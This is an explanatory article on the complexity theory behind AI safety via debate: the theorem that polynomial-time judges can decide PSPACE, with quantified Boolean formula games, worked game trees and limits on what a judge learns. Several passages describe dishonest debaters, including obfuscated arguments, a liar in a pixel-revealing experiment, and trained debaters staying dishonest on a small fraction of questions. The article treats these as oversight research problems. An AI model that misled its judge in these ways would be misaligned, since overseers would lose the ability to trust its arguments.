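# How debates judged in polynomial time can decide every PSPACE problem

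## The theorem and the ideas it rests on

In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, a debate is a game about a yes-or-no question. Two players take turns making short statements for opposite answers, and a judge with far less computing power reads the statements and picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to play this game before human judges, so that people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. The proposal draws on an older mathematical result that, when both players play as well as possible, a judge limited to polynomial time can correctly decide every problem in a large class called PSPACE.

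Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea with the board game Go. Suppose a novice wants to know the best move in a position. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, can name one, but the novice can't tell whether it is good. So a second copy of AlphaZero answers with a countermove, the first copy replies, and they continue until the game ends. The side with the higher score wins, so the novice can judge the result by knowing the rules and counting, without understanding why any move was strong.

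But the final score is evidence about the opening move only because both sides played well. If the second copy had blundered halfway through, a bad opening would have looked good. Much of the theory consists of stating exactly the condition that both sides play well.

### Problems, time and memory

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked of every possible input string. For example, given a list of towns and the roads between them (a graph), can you paint each town red or blue so that no road joins two towns of the same colour? Computer scientists identify the problem with its language, the set L of inputs whose answer is yes, so "x ∈ L" means "the answer on input x is yes". The letter n stands for the length of x.

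A procedure runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. One such procedure solves the two-colour question. It paints any town red, so that town's neighbours must be blue, their neighbours red, and so on, until either a road joins two towns of the same colour or every town connected to the first is coloured without a conflict. It colours towns with no connection to the first separately, in the same way. P is the class of decision problems that some procedure solves in polynomial time.

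With three colours the question seems to become much harder. A town next to a red one may be blue or green, and 100 towns allow 3¹⁰⁰ colourings, roughly 5 × 10⁴⁷. A finished colouring is still easy to check by comparing the two ends of each road, since 100 towns have at most 4,950 roads. NP is the class of problems for which a yes answer can be checked in this way. Whenever the answer is yes, some short string, called a witness, passes a polynomial-time check, and whenever the answer is no, every candidate fails. The definition doesn't require a witness for a no answer. *Proofs, Games, and Alternation* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000) points out that nobody knows of a short string that would prove to a polynomial-time reader that a network has *no* three-colouring.

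PSPACE contains every decision problem that some procedure can solve using memory no larger than a fixed power of n, however long it takes. One example is whether a network has more than K three-colourings, where K is part of the input. A procedure can write each colouring over the previous one, check it, and add one to a counter if it is valid. For 100 towns, this needs only a few hundred bits besides the input, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe.

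The standard model of a computer, the Turing machine, shows why a small memory can support a long computation. It has a strip of memory cells, a head that sits over one cell at a time, and a finite set of internal states that govern what it does next. A configuration consists of the machine's memory contents, head position and internal state at one moment. A machine with two internal states and three cells, each holding 0 or 1, has 2³ × 3 × 2 = 48 configurations. With ten states and 100 cells, it has 2¹⁰⁰ × 100 × 10, or more than 10³³. Each extra cell slightly more than doubles the number, so polynomial memory gives exponentially many configurations.

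A deterministic machine that returns to an earlier configuration loops forever. One that halts therefore never repeats a configuration, so it runs for at most an exponential number of steps. Some machines come close to this limit. A 100-bit binary counter, for example, goes through 2¹⁰⁰ values before it overflows, which takes about 40 trillion years at a billion values per second.

The classes satisfy P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE. Every problem in P is in NP because the checker can ignore the witness and solve the problem itself. Every problem in NP is in PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory can try each possible witness in turn, reusing the same memory. Most complexity theorists expect all three classes to differ, but nobody has proved that either inclusion is strict, or even that P differs from PSPACE.

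A recent result is related to the question of whether P equals PSPACE but does not settle it. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about formulas built from addition and multiplication. The complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, described this statement as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It does not automatically give P ≠ NP, as the Czech news report *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026) explains. If P does equal PSPACE, the theorem about debates is still true, but there is little point in holding one, since the judge could work out every answer alone in polynomial time.

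### The debate as a game

In a debate about a language L, two players, Alice and Bob, both see the input x. Alice argues that x ∈ L and Bob argues that x ∉ L, whichever is true. They take turns making statements s₁, s₂, …, sₖ, and each statement may depend on x and all earlier statements. The number of statements and their maximum length are set in advance, and both must be at most polynomial in n. The list of statements is called the transcript. The judge is a fixed polynomial-time procedure H that reads x and the transcript and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob wins. There are no draws, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

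In the looser version that Irving and colleagues intend for people, each player first chooses an answer, which may be the same as the other's, and a human decides who gave the most true and useful information. Proofs are possible only because the formal version fixes each player's side and replaces the human with an algorithm.

All the possible debates on one input form a game tree. The root is the empty transcript, each branch is a statement that the player to move could make, and each leaf is a finished transcript with the judge's verdict. If a debate has fifty statements of 20 bits each, the tree has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ leaves, and an actual debate reaches only one of them.

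A winning strategy is a rule that gives a player's reply to every position and makes that player win whatever the other does. Because the game is finite, has no draws, and nothing is hidden from either player, exactly one player has a winning strategy on any given input. Optimal play means that this player follows a winning strategy, while the other may write anything.

The debate *decides* L if Alice has a winning strategy on every x in L and Bob has one on every x outside it. When Alice moves first and Bob last, that amounts to

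x ∈ L if and only if ∃s₁ ∀s₂ ∃s₃ … ∀sₖ : H(x, s₁, …, sₖ) = 1,

where ∃ stands for "there is" and ∀ for "for every". Alice needs an opening that survives every reply by Bob, then an answer to whichever reply he picked, and so on to the end.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) includes the honest players' strategies in the definition of a debate. A debate is a triple (A, B, V), where A and B are specific programs for the honest players and V is the judge's program. Completeness requires that A win on every x in L against any opposing program, even one with unlimited running time. Soundness requires the same of B on every x outside L. This definition is handier for constructing a debate, because it names the strategies whose computational steps one later has to count.

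### The theorem

The theorem has two directions.

1. For every problem L in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge, and polynomial limits on the number and length of the statements, so that the resulting debate decides L.
2. Every problem that such a debate decides is in PSPACE.

In the first direction, the designer must choose the judge for a problem before any input arrives, and that same judge must work for every input. (A single judge can even work for all of PSPACE if one first translates each question into TQBF, the problem of deciding whether a formula with ∃ and ∀ in front of it is true.) The number of statements must also grow with the input. With a fixed number, say four, debates decide only the problems at one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with P and NP and lies inside PSPACE.

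In slides for an MIT course, Sudan (2003) compared the classes to ways of running an election in which the voters can do only polynomial-time computation. The voters can settle the problems in P if the candidates may not campaign, those in NP if a candidate may publish one position paper, and those in PSPACE if two candidates hold a full debate.

Complexity theorists knew all this decades before anyone proposed training AI systems by debate. Barrington and Maciel credit the result to Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, who stated it for alternating Turing machines. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) also find the idea of unlimited players convincing a polynomial-time judge in Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer's 1981 paper. Irving and colleagues prove the first direction in two sentences. They cite a theorem from Michael Sipser's textbook *Introduction to the Theory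 of Computation*, which says that any PSPACE problem has the ∃∀ form above, and observe that a debate with H as its judge evaluates that form. They write the equality as DEBATE = PSPACE but give no separate argument for the second direction, which follows from a search of the game tree that reuses its memory.

The theorem assumes that H, which stands in for a person, never makes a mistake and that the players have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They conclude from the theorem that a supervisor's weakness need not, in principle, limit how hard a question the players can settle. That seems a fair use of the theorem, but a guarantee that winning strategies exist is not evidence that training would find them.

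### What a designer has to check

Every PSPACE problem has a debate that decides it, but a particular set of rules may not be such a debate. A very small example, adapted from Barrington and Maciel, shows how rules can fail. The question is whether a road network has no three-colouring. Alice argues that it has none, and Bob makes the only statement, which is supposed to be a three-colouring.

The rules must first specify who speaks when, how long a statement may be and what makes it legal, and the judge must be able to recognise a breach. Here a legal statement assigns one of three colours to every town. Barrington and Maciel give the usual remedy for illegal moves, in which a player who makes one loses, and so does a player who wrongly challenges a legal move. A challenge therefore ends the debate either way, so the judge rules on at most one, and under optimal play nobody breaks the rules.

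Once the moves are settled, the designer can check whether the debate is correct. This takes two arguments, one giving Alice a winning strategy on the yes inputs and one giving Bob a winning strategy on the no inputs. Each strategy has to work against every opponent, even one whose moves make no sense. Both arguments are short in the example. If the network has a three-colouring, Bob writes it down and wins. If it has none, whatever he writes leaves some road with the same colour at both ends, so Alice wins without needing to say anything.

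The designer measures the judge's work against the length of the input, however long the computation that the debate replaces. For 100 towns, the judge makes at most 4,950 comparisons. The judge can often read far less. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that every PSPACE problem has a debate in which the judge inspects only O(log n) bits of the input and transcript combined, a number that grows by at most a constant each time the input doubles in length.

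The computing power the debaters need is a separate problem, even in the small debate. Bob wins by writing down a three-colouring, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one. If his computing power is limited, he can lose on a network that does have a colouring, and the debate then gives the wrong answer even though everyone followed the rules and the judge made no mistake. The 2018 theorem avoids this by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues describe later work that drops the assumption. In 2020 Barnes described "obfuscated arguments", dishonest arguments that one debater can produce with little computation but an equally powerful opponent cannot efficiently refute. Later protocols overcome them, but work for more limited classes of problems.

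Everything so far assumes that the judge is reliable and that H computes what it should. If the judge overlooks just one of the 4,950 roads, Bob can win on a network that has no three-colouring, provided he finds a colouring whose only fault is on that road.

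## Writing a question as a game: quantified Boolean formulas

The claim that a road network has no three-colouring is about every colouring, so the small debate about it had a single statement, in which Bob, who disputes the claim, picked a colouring. Other questions mix "there is" with "for every" many times. To write such a question as a debate, a designer gives Alice a move for each "there is" and Bob a move for each "for every". Quantified Boolean formulas are the standard way to do this, and a short induction proves that the resulting game gives the right answer.

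### Formulas and quantifiers

A Boolean variable has the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). A Boolean formula combines variables with ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or", which allows both) and ¬ ("not"). For example, (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) is true exactly when x and y differ, because the left bracket is false when both are 0 and the right bracket is false when both are 1. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is a set of literals joined by ∨, and a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF) is a set of clauses joined by ∧. Once every variable has a value, checking whether the formula is true takes polynomial time.

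Quantifiers turn a formula into a claim that is either true or false. ∃x φ is true if φ is true for x = 0 or for x = 1, and ∀x φ is true if φ is true for both. Minea (2019), in *PSPACE-Completeness. Games*, evaluates such a formula by replacing ∃x φ with the "or" of its two cases and ∀x φ with the "and" of them until no variables are left.

The order of the quantifiers matters. Minea's example is the formula above with two different prefixes:

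- ∀x ∃y (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) is true, because y can depend on x.
- ∃x ∀y (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) is false, because no single x differs from both 0 and 1.

TQBF is the problem of deciding whether a formula is true when all its quantifiers come at the front and every variable is quantified. Mennicke (2025) points out in *Complexity Theory* that two special cases are familiar problems. If every quantifier is ∃, the problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies the formula, which is in NP. If every quantifier is ∀, the problem is to decide whether all assignments satisfy it.

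### The game and its proof

Let φ be the formula Q₁x₁ Q₂x₂ … Qₖxₖ ψ, where each Qᵢ is ∃ or ∀ and ψ contains no quantifiers. The players go through the variables from left to right. Alice chooses the value of each ∃ variable and Bob chooses the value of each ∀ variable, and both see all earlier choices. At the end, the judge evaluates ψ on the chosen values. Alice wins if ψ is true; otherwise Bob wins.

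In the game for ∃x ∀y (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y), Alice chooses x first, and Bob wins by giving y the same value. If the quantifiers are changed to ∀x ∃y, Bob chooses x first, and Alice wins by giving y the opposite value.

In both cases the player with the winning strategy is the one who is right about whether φ is true. In his MIT lecture *Games, Generalized Geography*, Sipser says that this follows with almost no work, since "Alice has a winning strategy" and "φ is true" expand into the same sequence of "there is" and "for every". He asks his students to accept without proof that one side always has a winning strategy, and mentions that a simple induction proves it. The induction is worth doing because it proves both facts together and shows what each player has to do to win.

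The claim is that Alice has a winning strategy whenever φ is true, and Bob has one whenever φ is false. They can't both have one, since playing the two strategies against each other would produce a transcript with two winners. So φ is true exactly when Alice has a winning strategy. The proof is by induction on k, the number of quantifiers.

If k = 0, there are no variables, so the players make no moves. The judge evaluates ψ, which contains only constants, and declares Alice the winner if it is true and Bob if it is false.

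Now suppose that the claim holds for all formulas with k − 1 quantifiers. Remove the first quantifier from φ, and write φ₀ for what remains when x₁ = 0 and φ₁ for what remains when x₁ = 1. After the first move, the rest of the game is exactly the game on φ₀ or on φ₁, and the claim already holds for both. That leaves four cases:

- The first quantifier is ∃ and φ is true. Then φ₀ or φ₁ is true. Alice picks a value that leaves a true formula, and from there she has a winning strategy.
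- The first quantifier is ∃ and φ is false. Then φ₀ and φ₁ are both false. Whichever value Alice picks, Bob has a winning strategy in what remains.
- The first quantifier is ∀ and φ is true. Then φ₀ and φ₁ are both true, so Alice has a winning strategy whichever value Bob picks.
- The first quantifier is ∀ and φ is false. Then φ₀ or φ₁ is false. Bob picks a value that leaves a false formula, and from there he has a winning strategy.

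This completes the proof. If φ is true, Alice wins by always moving so that the remaining formula is true, and Bob cannot make it false. If φ is false, Bob wins by always moving so that the remaining formula is false. These strategies are simple to state but harder to follow, because the player must know which of two slightly shorter quantified formulas is true. That is the same kind of problem as the original, though the judge never has to solve it.

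The proof doesn't assume that ∃ and ∀ alternate, that ψ is in conjunctive normal form, or that a variable has only two possible values. A designer can therefore vary all three.

### A game with sixteen endings

Barbosa (2018), in *Other PSPACE-complete problems*, gives an example with three variables. Adding a fourth variable and a fourth clause gives each player two moves:

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₄)

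Four binary choices give 16 leaves. In the tree below, the two numbers at the end of a line are the judge's verdicts for x₄ = 0 and x₄ = 1, where 1 means Alice wins.

```
start: value 1 (Alice sets x1)
├── x1 = 0: value 0 (Bob sets x2)
│   ├── x2 = 0: value 0 (Alice sets x3)
│   │   ├── x3 = 0: value 0 (Bob sets x4)   leaves 0, 0
│   │   └── x3 = 1: value 0 (Bob sets x4)   leaves 0, 0
│   └── x2 = 1: value 0 (Alice sets x3)
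│       ├── x3 = 0: value 0 (Bob sets x4)   leaves 1, 0
│       └── x3 = 1: value 0 (Bob sets x4)   leaves 0, 0
└── x1 = 1: value 1 (Bob sets x2)
    ├── x2 = 0: value 1 (Alice sets x3)
    │   ├── x3 = 0: value 0 (Bob sets x4)   leaves 0, 0
    │   └── x3 = 1: value 1 (Bob sets x4)   leaves 1, 1
    └── x2 = 1: value 1 (Alice sets x3)
        ├── x3 = 0: value 1 (Bob sets x4)   leaves 1, 1
        └── x3 = 1: value 0 (Bob sets x4)   leaves 0, 0
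```

We compute the values from the leaves upwards. Where Bob moves, the value is 1 only if both branches have the value 1, because he will take a 0 if there is one. Where Alice moves, a single 1 is enough. After x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0, for example, Bob chooses between a leaf where Alice wins and one where she loses, so the position has the value 0.

Alice wins at only 5 of the 16 leaves, but the value at the start is 1, so she can always win. She sets x₁ = 1, which makes the first and last clauses true whatever happens later. The two middle clauses are both true exactly when x₂ and x₃ differ, so she waits for Bob to choose x₂ and sets x₃ to the opposite value. Bob's choices can then lead to four different leaves, and she wins at all of them. She wins at the fifth leaf, (0, 1, 0, 0), only because Bob chose the wrong value for x₄.

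Barbosa also changes one sign, so that the third clause becomes (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃). In the four-variable version, Alice now wins at 6 leaves instead of 5, so she would win more often if both players chose at random. But the formula is now false, because she no longer has a winning strategy. Bob can set x₂ = 0, and then the second clause requires x₃ = 1 while the third requires x₃ = 0.

The order of the moves can matter just as much as the clauses. Go back to the original formula, and suppose that Alice must choose x₃ before Bob chooses x₂:

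∃x₁ ∃x₃ ∀x₂ ∀x₄ (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₄)

This formula is false, even though the judge would give the same verdict on every assignment as before. If Alice sets x₁ = 0, Bob sets x₂ = 0 and makes the first clause false. If she sets x₁ = 1, he sets x₂ equal to her x₃ and makes one of the two middle clauses false. Sipser explains that moving an ∃ to the left of a ∀ makes the claim stronger, because one choice then has to work against every reply.

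### Who may set which variable

Other versions of the game let players choose the order in which they set the variables. Rahman and Watson (2020), in *Complexity of Unordered CNF Games*, trace two of these to papers that Schaefer published in 1976 and 1978. In the unordered game, a player sets any variable that has no value yet. In the partitioned game, each player owns half the variables and may set them in any order. Schaefer proved that deciding who wins is PSPACE-complete for both games, which means, roughly, that they are as hard as any problem in PSPACE. His proof for the unordered game used clauses of up to 11 literals, and his proof for the partitioned game put no limit on clause length. Rahman and Watson showed that clauses of five literals are enough for PSPACE-completeness in both games, and that with two literals per clause the winner can be decided in linear time.

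So free order doesn't make the games weaker, but it does make them harder to design. Rahman and Watson give an example. Alice moves first in the unordered game on

x₀ ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃)

and wins by setting x₀ = 1 and then, after Bob's reply, setting one of the remaining variables to 1. A standard trick for breaking up long clauses links the pieces with new variables, and here it gives

x₀ ∧ (x₁ ∨ z₁) ∧ (¬z₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ z₂) ∧ (¬z₂ ∨ x₃).

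For any given values of the x's, the new formula has suitable z's exactly when the old formula is true. But now Bob wins. Alice still has to open with x₀ = 1, and Bob answers x₁ = 0, which forces her to set z₁ = 1. He then sets x₂ = 0, which forces z₂ = 1, and setting x₃ = 0 makes the last clause false. This is a good reason to keep the order fixed. In the ordered game, adding the z's doesn't change who wins if Alice chooses them at the end, when she knows all the x's.

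### Longer statements

The designer can group consecutive variables of the same player into one statement, so that a debater can write down a map colouring in one turn instead of one bit at a time. Sudan (2003), in *Advanced Complexity Theory*, defines TQBF this way, with each quantifier covering a block of variables. The induction still works, with more than two possible values per move. But the designer can't group variables across a move by the opponent. Combining Alice's x₁ and x₃ into a single opening statement would turn the true four-variable formula into the false one.

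Sudan's slides also contain a problem that suits long statements. Given a Boolean formula written as an "or" of "ands", is there an equivalent formula of the same kind with fewer than K literals? Alice writes down a shorter formula, and Bob replies with an assignment on which he claims the two formulas differ. The judge evaluates both formulas on that assignment. Bob wins if they differ, which cannot happen if Alice's formula is equivalent to the original.

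When statements are longer, some strings of bits may be meaningless. For example, two bits per town give four codes for only three colours, so the rules need to deal with the fourth code. Let L(y) mean that y is a legal statement. A move by Alice then has the form ∃y (L(y) ∧ …), and a move by Bob has the form ∀y (L(y) → …), where "A → B" is short for ¬A ∨ B. An illegal statement by Alice makes the formula false, and one by Bob makes it true, so the first player to break the rules loses. Using ∧ for Bob's move as well is an easy mistake, and it lets Bob win the debate about three-colourings on every network by writing the unused code.

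In the extended game of Goldberg (2022), in *Computational Complexity*, statements can also select part of the formula. Once all the variables have values, Bob picks a clause and Alice picks a literal in it. She wins if the literal is true. Suppose Alice makes a mistake in the four-variable game and the values are 1, 1, 1, 0. Bob picks the third clause, (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃), and she has no true literal to choose. The two extra moves don't change who can win, since a formula in conjunctive normal form is true exactly when every clause contains a true literal.

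### Strict turns and the opening move

Many statements of the theorem have the players take turns strictly, but a formula may have several ∃s in a row. Sipser and Minea both give two remedies. The same player can make several moves in succession, or the designer can insert quantifiers for dummy variables that don't occur in ψ. The false formula above, with its prefix ∃x₁ ∃x₃ ∀x₂ ∀x₄, becomes

∃x₁ ∀d ∃x₃ ∀x₂ ∃e ∀x₄

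with d and e as dummies. The judge ignores them, so they can't change the result. If a formula starts with ∀ and the rules say that Alice opens, a dummy ∃ in front solves that too. (In the unordered game, dummies need more care, because a player can use one to pass at a convenient moment.)

When the players are people or trained systems, going first could still be an advantage or a disadvantage. Irving and colleagues suggest measuring the effect and correcting for it, for example by holding two debates with the order reversed, giving one side bonus points as in Go, or having both players speak simultaneously. Simultaneous speech is risky when the debate has to decide a formula. In the four-variable game after x₁ = 1, Alice needs x₃ to differ from x₂. If both players choose at once, neither has a winning strategy and each can do no better than toss a coin, so Alice wins only half the time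 even though the formula is true.

### Arguing the other side

Debating the claim that a formula is false requires swapping ∃ and ∀ and negating what follows them. The negation of ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ψ is ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ¬ψ. Goldberg describes the same operation on machines, swapping the two kinds of choice and the two verdicts. In a debate, Alice and Bob trade variables and the judge's output flips. If Alice argues that the four-variable formula is false, she sets x₂ and x₄, and Bob sets x₁ and x₃. Bob then wins with the strategy Alice used when she argued that the formula was true.

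Any debate that decides a problem therefore gives one for the opposite problem, with the same number of statements and the same work for the judge. In Sudan's example, the opposite claim is that no shorter formula exists. Bob now proposes a shorter formula, and Alice looks for an assignment that shows it is wrong. Nobody knows how to do the same for NP witnesses.

### Draws, and answers longer than one bit

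A debate can't end in a draw, so if the game can, we must decide which debater wins when it does. A draw counts as a win for Bob if the question is whether the first player can force a win at noughts and crosses, and for Alice if the question is whether the first player can at least avoid losing. Together, the two debates determine whether the first player wins, draws or loses under perfect play.

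Irving and colleagues also consider replacing the verdict with a score, where Alice gets a number between −1 and 1 and Bob gets its negative. Their reason is that if only winning counts, a debater who is behind has nothing to lose by gambling on a misleading argument. This concern applies to imperfect players, since the margin is irrelevant when a player has a winning strategy.

The answer to many questions is a number, a plan or a document. If the answer has m bits, the designer can hold m debates, each about whether a particular bit is 1. Alternatively, Alice can state the whole answer first, and the debate is then about whether it is correct. Alice now has a winning strategy on every input, which starts with stating the correct answer, so the designer takes the answer from her opening statement rather than from who won.

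Irving and colleagues use a version of this for choosing a holiday. Alice names a destination, Bob names another, and a judge who can compare any two places picks the better one. If Alice names anything but the best destination, Bob can name a better one and win. The corresponding claim is ∃a ∀b "a is at least as good as b". The debate needs only two statements, however many destinations there are.

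Irving and colleagues propose that when an answer is too long for the judge to read, such as a 100-page report, the players commit to it at the start and show the judge only small parts during the debate. This works only if nobody can fake those parts.

Making the liar commit to an answer in advance can help the honest player a lot. "AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which an honest player and a liar took turns revealing pixels to a classifier. The classifier saw six pixels in all and had to name the digit. A search program chose the moves for both players. The honest player won 74.4% of the games when the liar could win by getting the classifier to name any wrong digit, and 88.9% when the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start. The second figure was higher even though the experiment tried all nine possible lies and counted the liar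 as the winner if any of them worked. In a yes-or-no debate, Bob is always committed in this way because he has only one answer to defend.

### The 2018 proof

With these conventions in place, the short proof by Irving and colleagues is easy to follow. It covers the first direction of the theorem, that every problem L in PSPACE has a debate that decides it. They write q for the input and |q| for its length. The whole proof, slightly reworded, is this:

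> Theorem 8.9 of Sipser's textbook gives a polynomial-time function H and a number n, polynomial in |q|, such that q ∈ L if and only if ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃xₙ₋₁ : H(q, x₀, …, xₙ₋₁) = 1. A debate judged by H therefore decides whether q ∈ L.

The textbook theorem is that TQBF is PSPACE-complete. This means TQBF is in PSPACE, and for every L in PSPACE, a polynomial-time translation turns each input q into a quantified Boolean formula φ_q that is true exactly when q ∈ L. This gives a formula for each input, but the debate needs one judge for all inputs and a number of moves set in advance. Three steps provide both.

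1. Let p(|q|) be a limit on the running time of the translation. In that time it can't write more than p(|q|) variables, so φ_q has at most that many.
2. Set out 2p(|q|) moves, alternating between the players and starting with Alice. Go through the variables of φ_q in order, and give each one the next move that belongs to the right player. This skips at most one move per variable, so there are always enough. The unused moves become dummies, and one more dummy for Alice at the end matches the ∃ that closes the formula in the paper.
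3. Let H be the procedure that translates q into φ_q, reads the players' bits as values for its variables, ignores the dummies, and evaluates the part without quantifiers. Each of these steps takes polynomial time.

By the induction, Alice has a winning strategy in this debate exactly when φ_q is true, and φ_q is true exactly when q ∈ L. The players can run the translation from q to φ_q too, so both know which formula they are playing on.

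The remaining difficulty is translating the problem into a formula. A formula of polynomial length is too short to list every configuration of an exponentially long computation. The textbook proof gets around this by repeatedly cutting the computation in half, and Irving and colleagues take that result as given.

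## Why the judge needs to read only one line of play

A debate on a formula with 100 quantifiers can go in more than 10³⁰ ways, and the judge sees only one of them. Whether the formula is true depends on the whole tree of possible moves, but if both debaters play optimally, the judge's verdict on that one line is always right.

### Tree, strategy and transcript

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns making one-bit moves, n in total, where n is even. The game tree has 2ⁿ leaves, because each move doubles the number of possible lines of play.

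A strategy for Alice covers far fewer leaves than the full game tree. It fixes her move at each of her n/2 turns, so the tree branches only where Bob moves and has 2^(n/2) leaves. To prove that the strategy wins, it is enough to check that Alice wins at all of those leaves.

A transcript is only n bits long and ends at a single leaf. A strategy for Alice and a strategy for Bob together determine every move, so they have exactly one leaf in common.

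| Moves | Leaves in the tree | Leaves under one strategy | Bits in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 | 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 100 |
| 200 | 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.61 × 10⁶⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 200 |

A computer checking a billion leaves per second would take about 13 days to check a strategy for a 100-move game, and about 40 trillion years to check the whole tree. For a 200-move game, checking the strategy would take 40 trillion years, while the judge would read only 100 more bits.

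### How the value reaches the leaf

A position has the value 1 if Alice can win from it and 0 if Bob can. In the last section, we found these values for the four-variable game by working up from the leaves, which is called backward induction. The proof in that section also showed that the player who can win always has a move that keeps the win, and that no move by the opponent can take it away.

If the player who can win always chooses moves that preserve the win, the value stays the same from the root to the leaf. The value at the root is the answer to the question, and the value at the leaf is the judge's verdict, so the judge learns the answer from one leaf.

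The game's value changes only when a player who could have won makes a losing move. One such mistake makes the verdict wrong, and a second makes it right again, but only by luck. In the four-variable game, the line 0, 1, 0, 0 contains two such mistakes. Alice could have won, but her opening move, x₁ = 0, puts Bob in a winning position. Bob then makes a losing move of his own, x₄ = 0, and Alice wins.

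If the formula is true and Alice follows a winning strategy, she wins however well Bob plays. But the judge doesn't know which player can win, since the debate is supposed to settle that, and so has to rely on both of them to play well.

### What the judge can tell from a transcript

In the four-variable game

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₄),

Alice wins by setting x₁ = 1 and then making x₃ the opposite of x₂. Suppose she sets x₁ = 1 and Bob sets x₂ = 0, but she then sets x₃ = 0. The second clause, (x₂ ∨ x₃), is now false, so Bob wins whatever value he gives x₄. Both players followed the rules and the judge evaluates the clauses correctly, but the wrong side wins, because the formula is true.

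The judge's check does not reveal Alice's mistake. In the false formula from the last section, the third clause is (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) instead. If the players again choose 1, 0, 0, 0, the second clause fails as before and Bob wins, this time correctly. The judge reads the same four bits and finds the same broken clause in both debates. Setting x₃ = 1 would have saved Alice in the true formula, but it would have broken the third clause in the false one.

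In a debate of four moves, the judge could check the other value of x₃ too, but in a debate of 100 moves, an alternative to the tenth move leads to a tree with 2⁹⁰ leaves, too many to check.

The judge knows for certain only that these particular values make the formula after the quantifiers true or false. This proves the answer if Alice chooses every variable and wins, because her values are then a witness of the kind that NP requires. It also does so if Bob chooses every variable and wins, since his values are a counterexample. But when both players have moves that matter, a win for Alice proves only that one line of play ends well for her, and Bob may have lost because he chose badly.

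The transcript is therefore evidence only to the extent that the players are good. Suppose the player defending the correct answer makes a mistake that gives away the win on one move in a hundred. The chance of getting through 50 moves without such a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Some mistakes will do no harm because the opponent then makes one that gives the win back, but a strong opponent won't do so often.

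Proposals for training AI systems by debate make the same assumption. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines an argument that a model trained this way is safe, requires both debaters to be honest when each plays a best response to the other. That condition doesn't cover a debater who plays less well. In classic debate, a debater who fails to find the flaw in an opponent's argument loses.

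According to Li and colleagues, if honest play wins whatever the opponent does, training debaters to win as often as possible leads to an equilibrium in which they are honest on all but a small fraction of questions. A judge with one transcript can't tell whether the question is in that fraction. Li and colleagues designed their own protocol to make honesty the best policy on every question.

### Why the judge can't read the strategy instead

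A winning strategy does prove the answer, so it might seem better to ask Alice for the whole strategy and do without Bob. In the four-variable game this works. Her strategy is x₁ = 1 and x₃ = ¬x₂, and putting these into the clauses gives

(1 ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₂) ∧ (1 ∨ ¬x₄),

which is true for all values of x₂ and x₄. Logicians call such replies Skolem functions when they belong to the ∃ player and Herbrand functions when they belong to the ∀ player, as *Reintroducing the Second Player in EPR* (2026) explains.

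*Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (Karthikeyan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets out two checks for a strategy of this kind. Each function may use only variables that the opponent has already set, and substituting the functions into the formula must give the truth value the player needs for every choice by the opponent. The second check isn't enough by itself. If Alice has to choose x₃ before Bob chooses x₂, the formula is false, yet x₃ = ¬x₂ still makes every clause true. She can't follow this strategy because she doesn't know x₂ when she chooses x₃.

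Karthikeyan and colleagues also tested how practical this is on benchmark formulas for TQBF solvers. Their method lets someone prove that they know a winning strategy without revealing it. Of the formulas for which they could obtain a strategy, it verified 82% within 100 seconds. Many formulas that come up in practice evidently have strategies of manageable size, although the 82% excludes formulas with no available strategy. They note that a strategy can be much larger than another kind of proof that the same formula is false.

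Alice's strategy may be far too long to write down. In a debate of 100 moves that Alice opens, her last reply can depend on 49 bits from Bob, so a table for that reply alone has 2⁴⁹ rows. The tables for all her moves have 2⁵⁰ − 1 rows in total. A Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates, is often much shorter than a table. For example, the circuit for ¬x₂ is a single gate. However, there is no guarantee of finding a short circuit.

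By definition, every 2,000-bit number that isn't prime has a divisor other than 1 and itself. To debate this claim, Bob names such a number and Alice names such a divisor. The judge reads this transcript, which is at most 4,000 bits long, then checks that Bob's number isn't prime and does one division, all in polynomial time. But a circuit for Alice's whole strategy would have to find a divisor of every such number, and nobody knows how to build one of manageable size.

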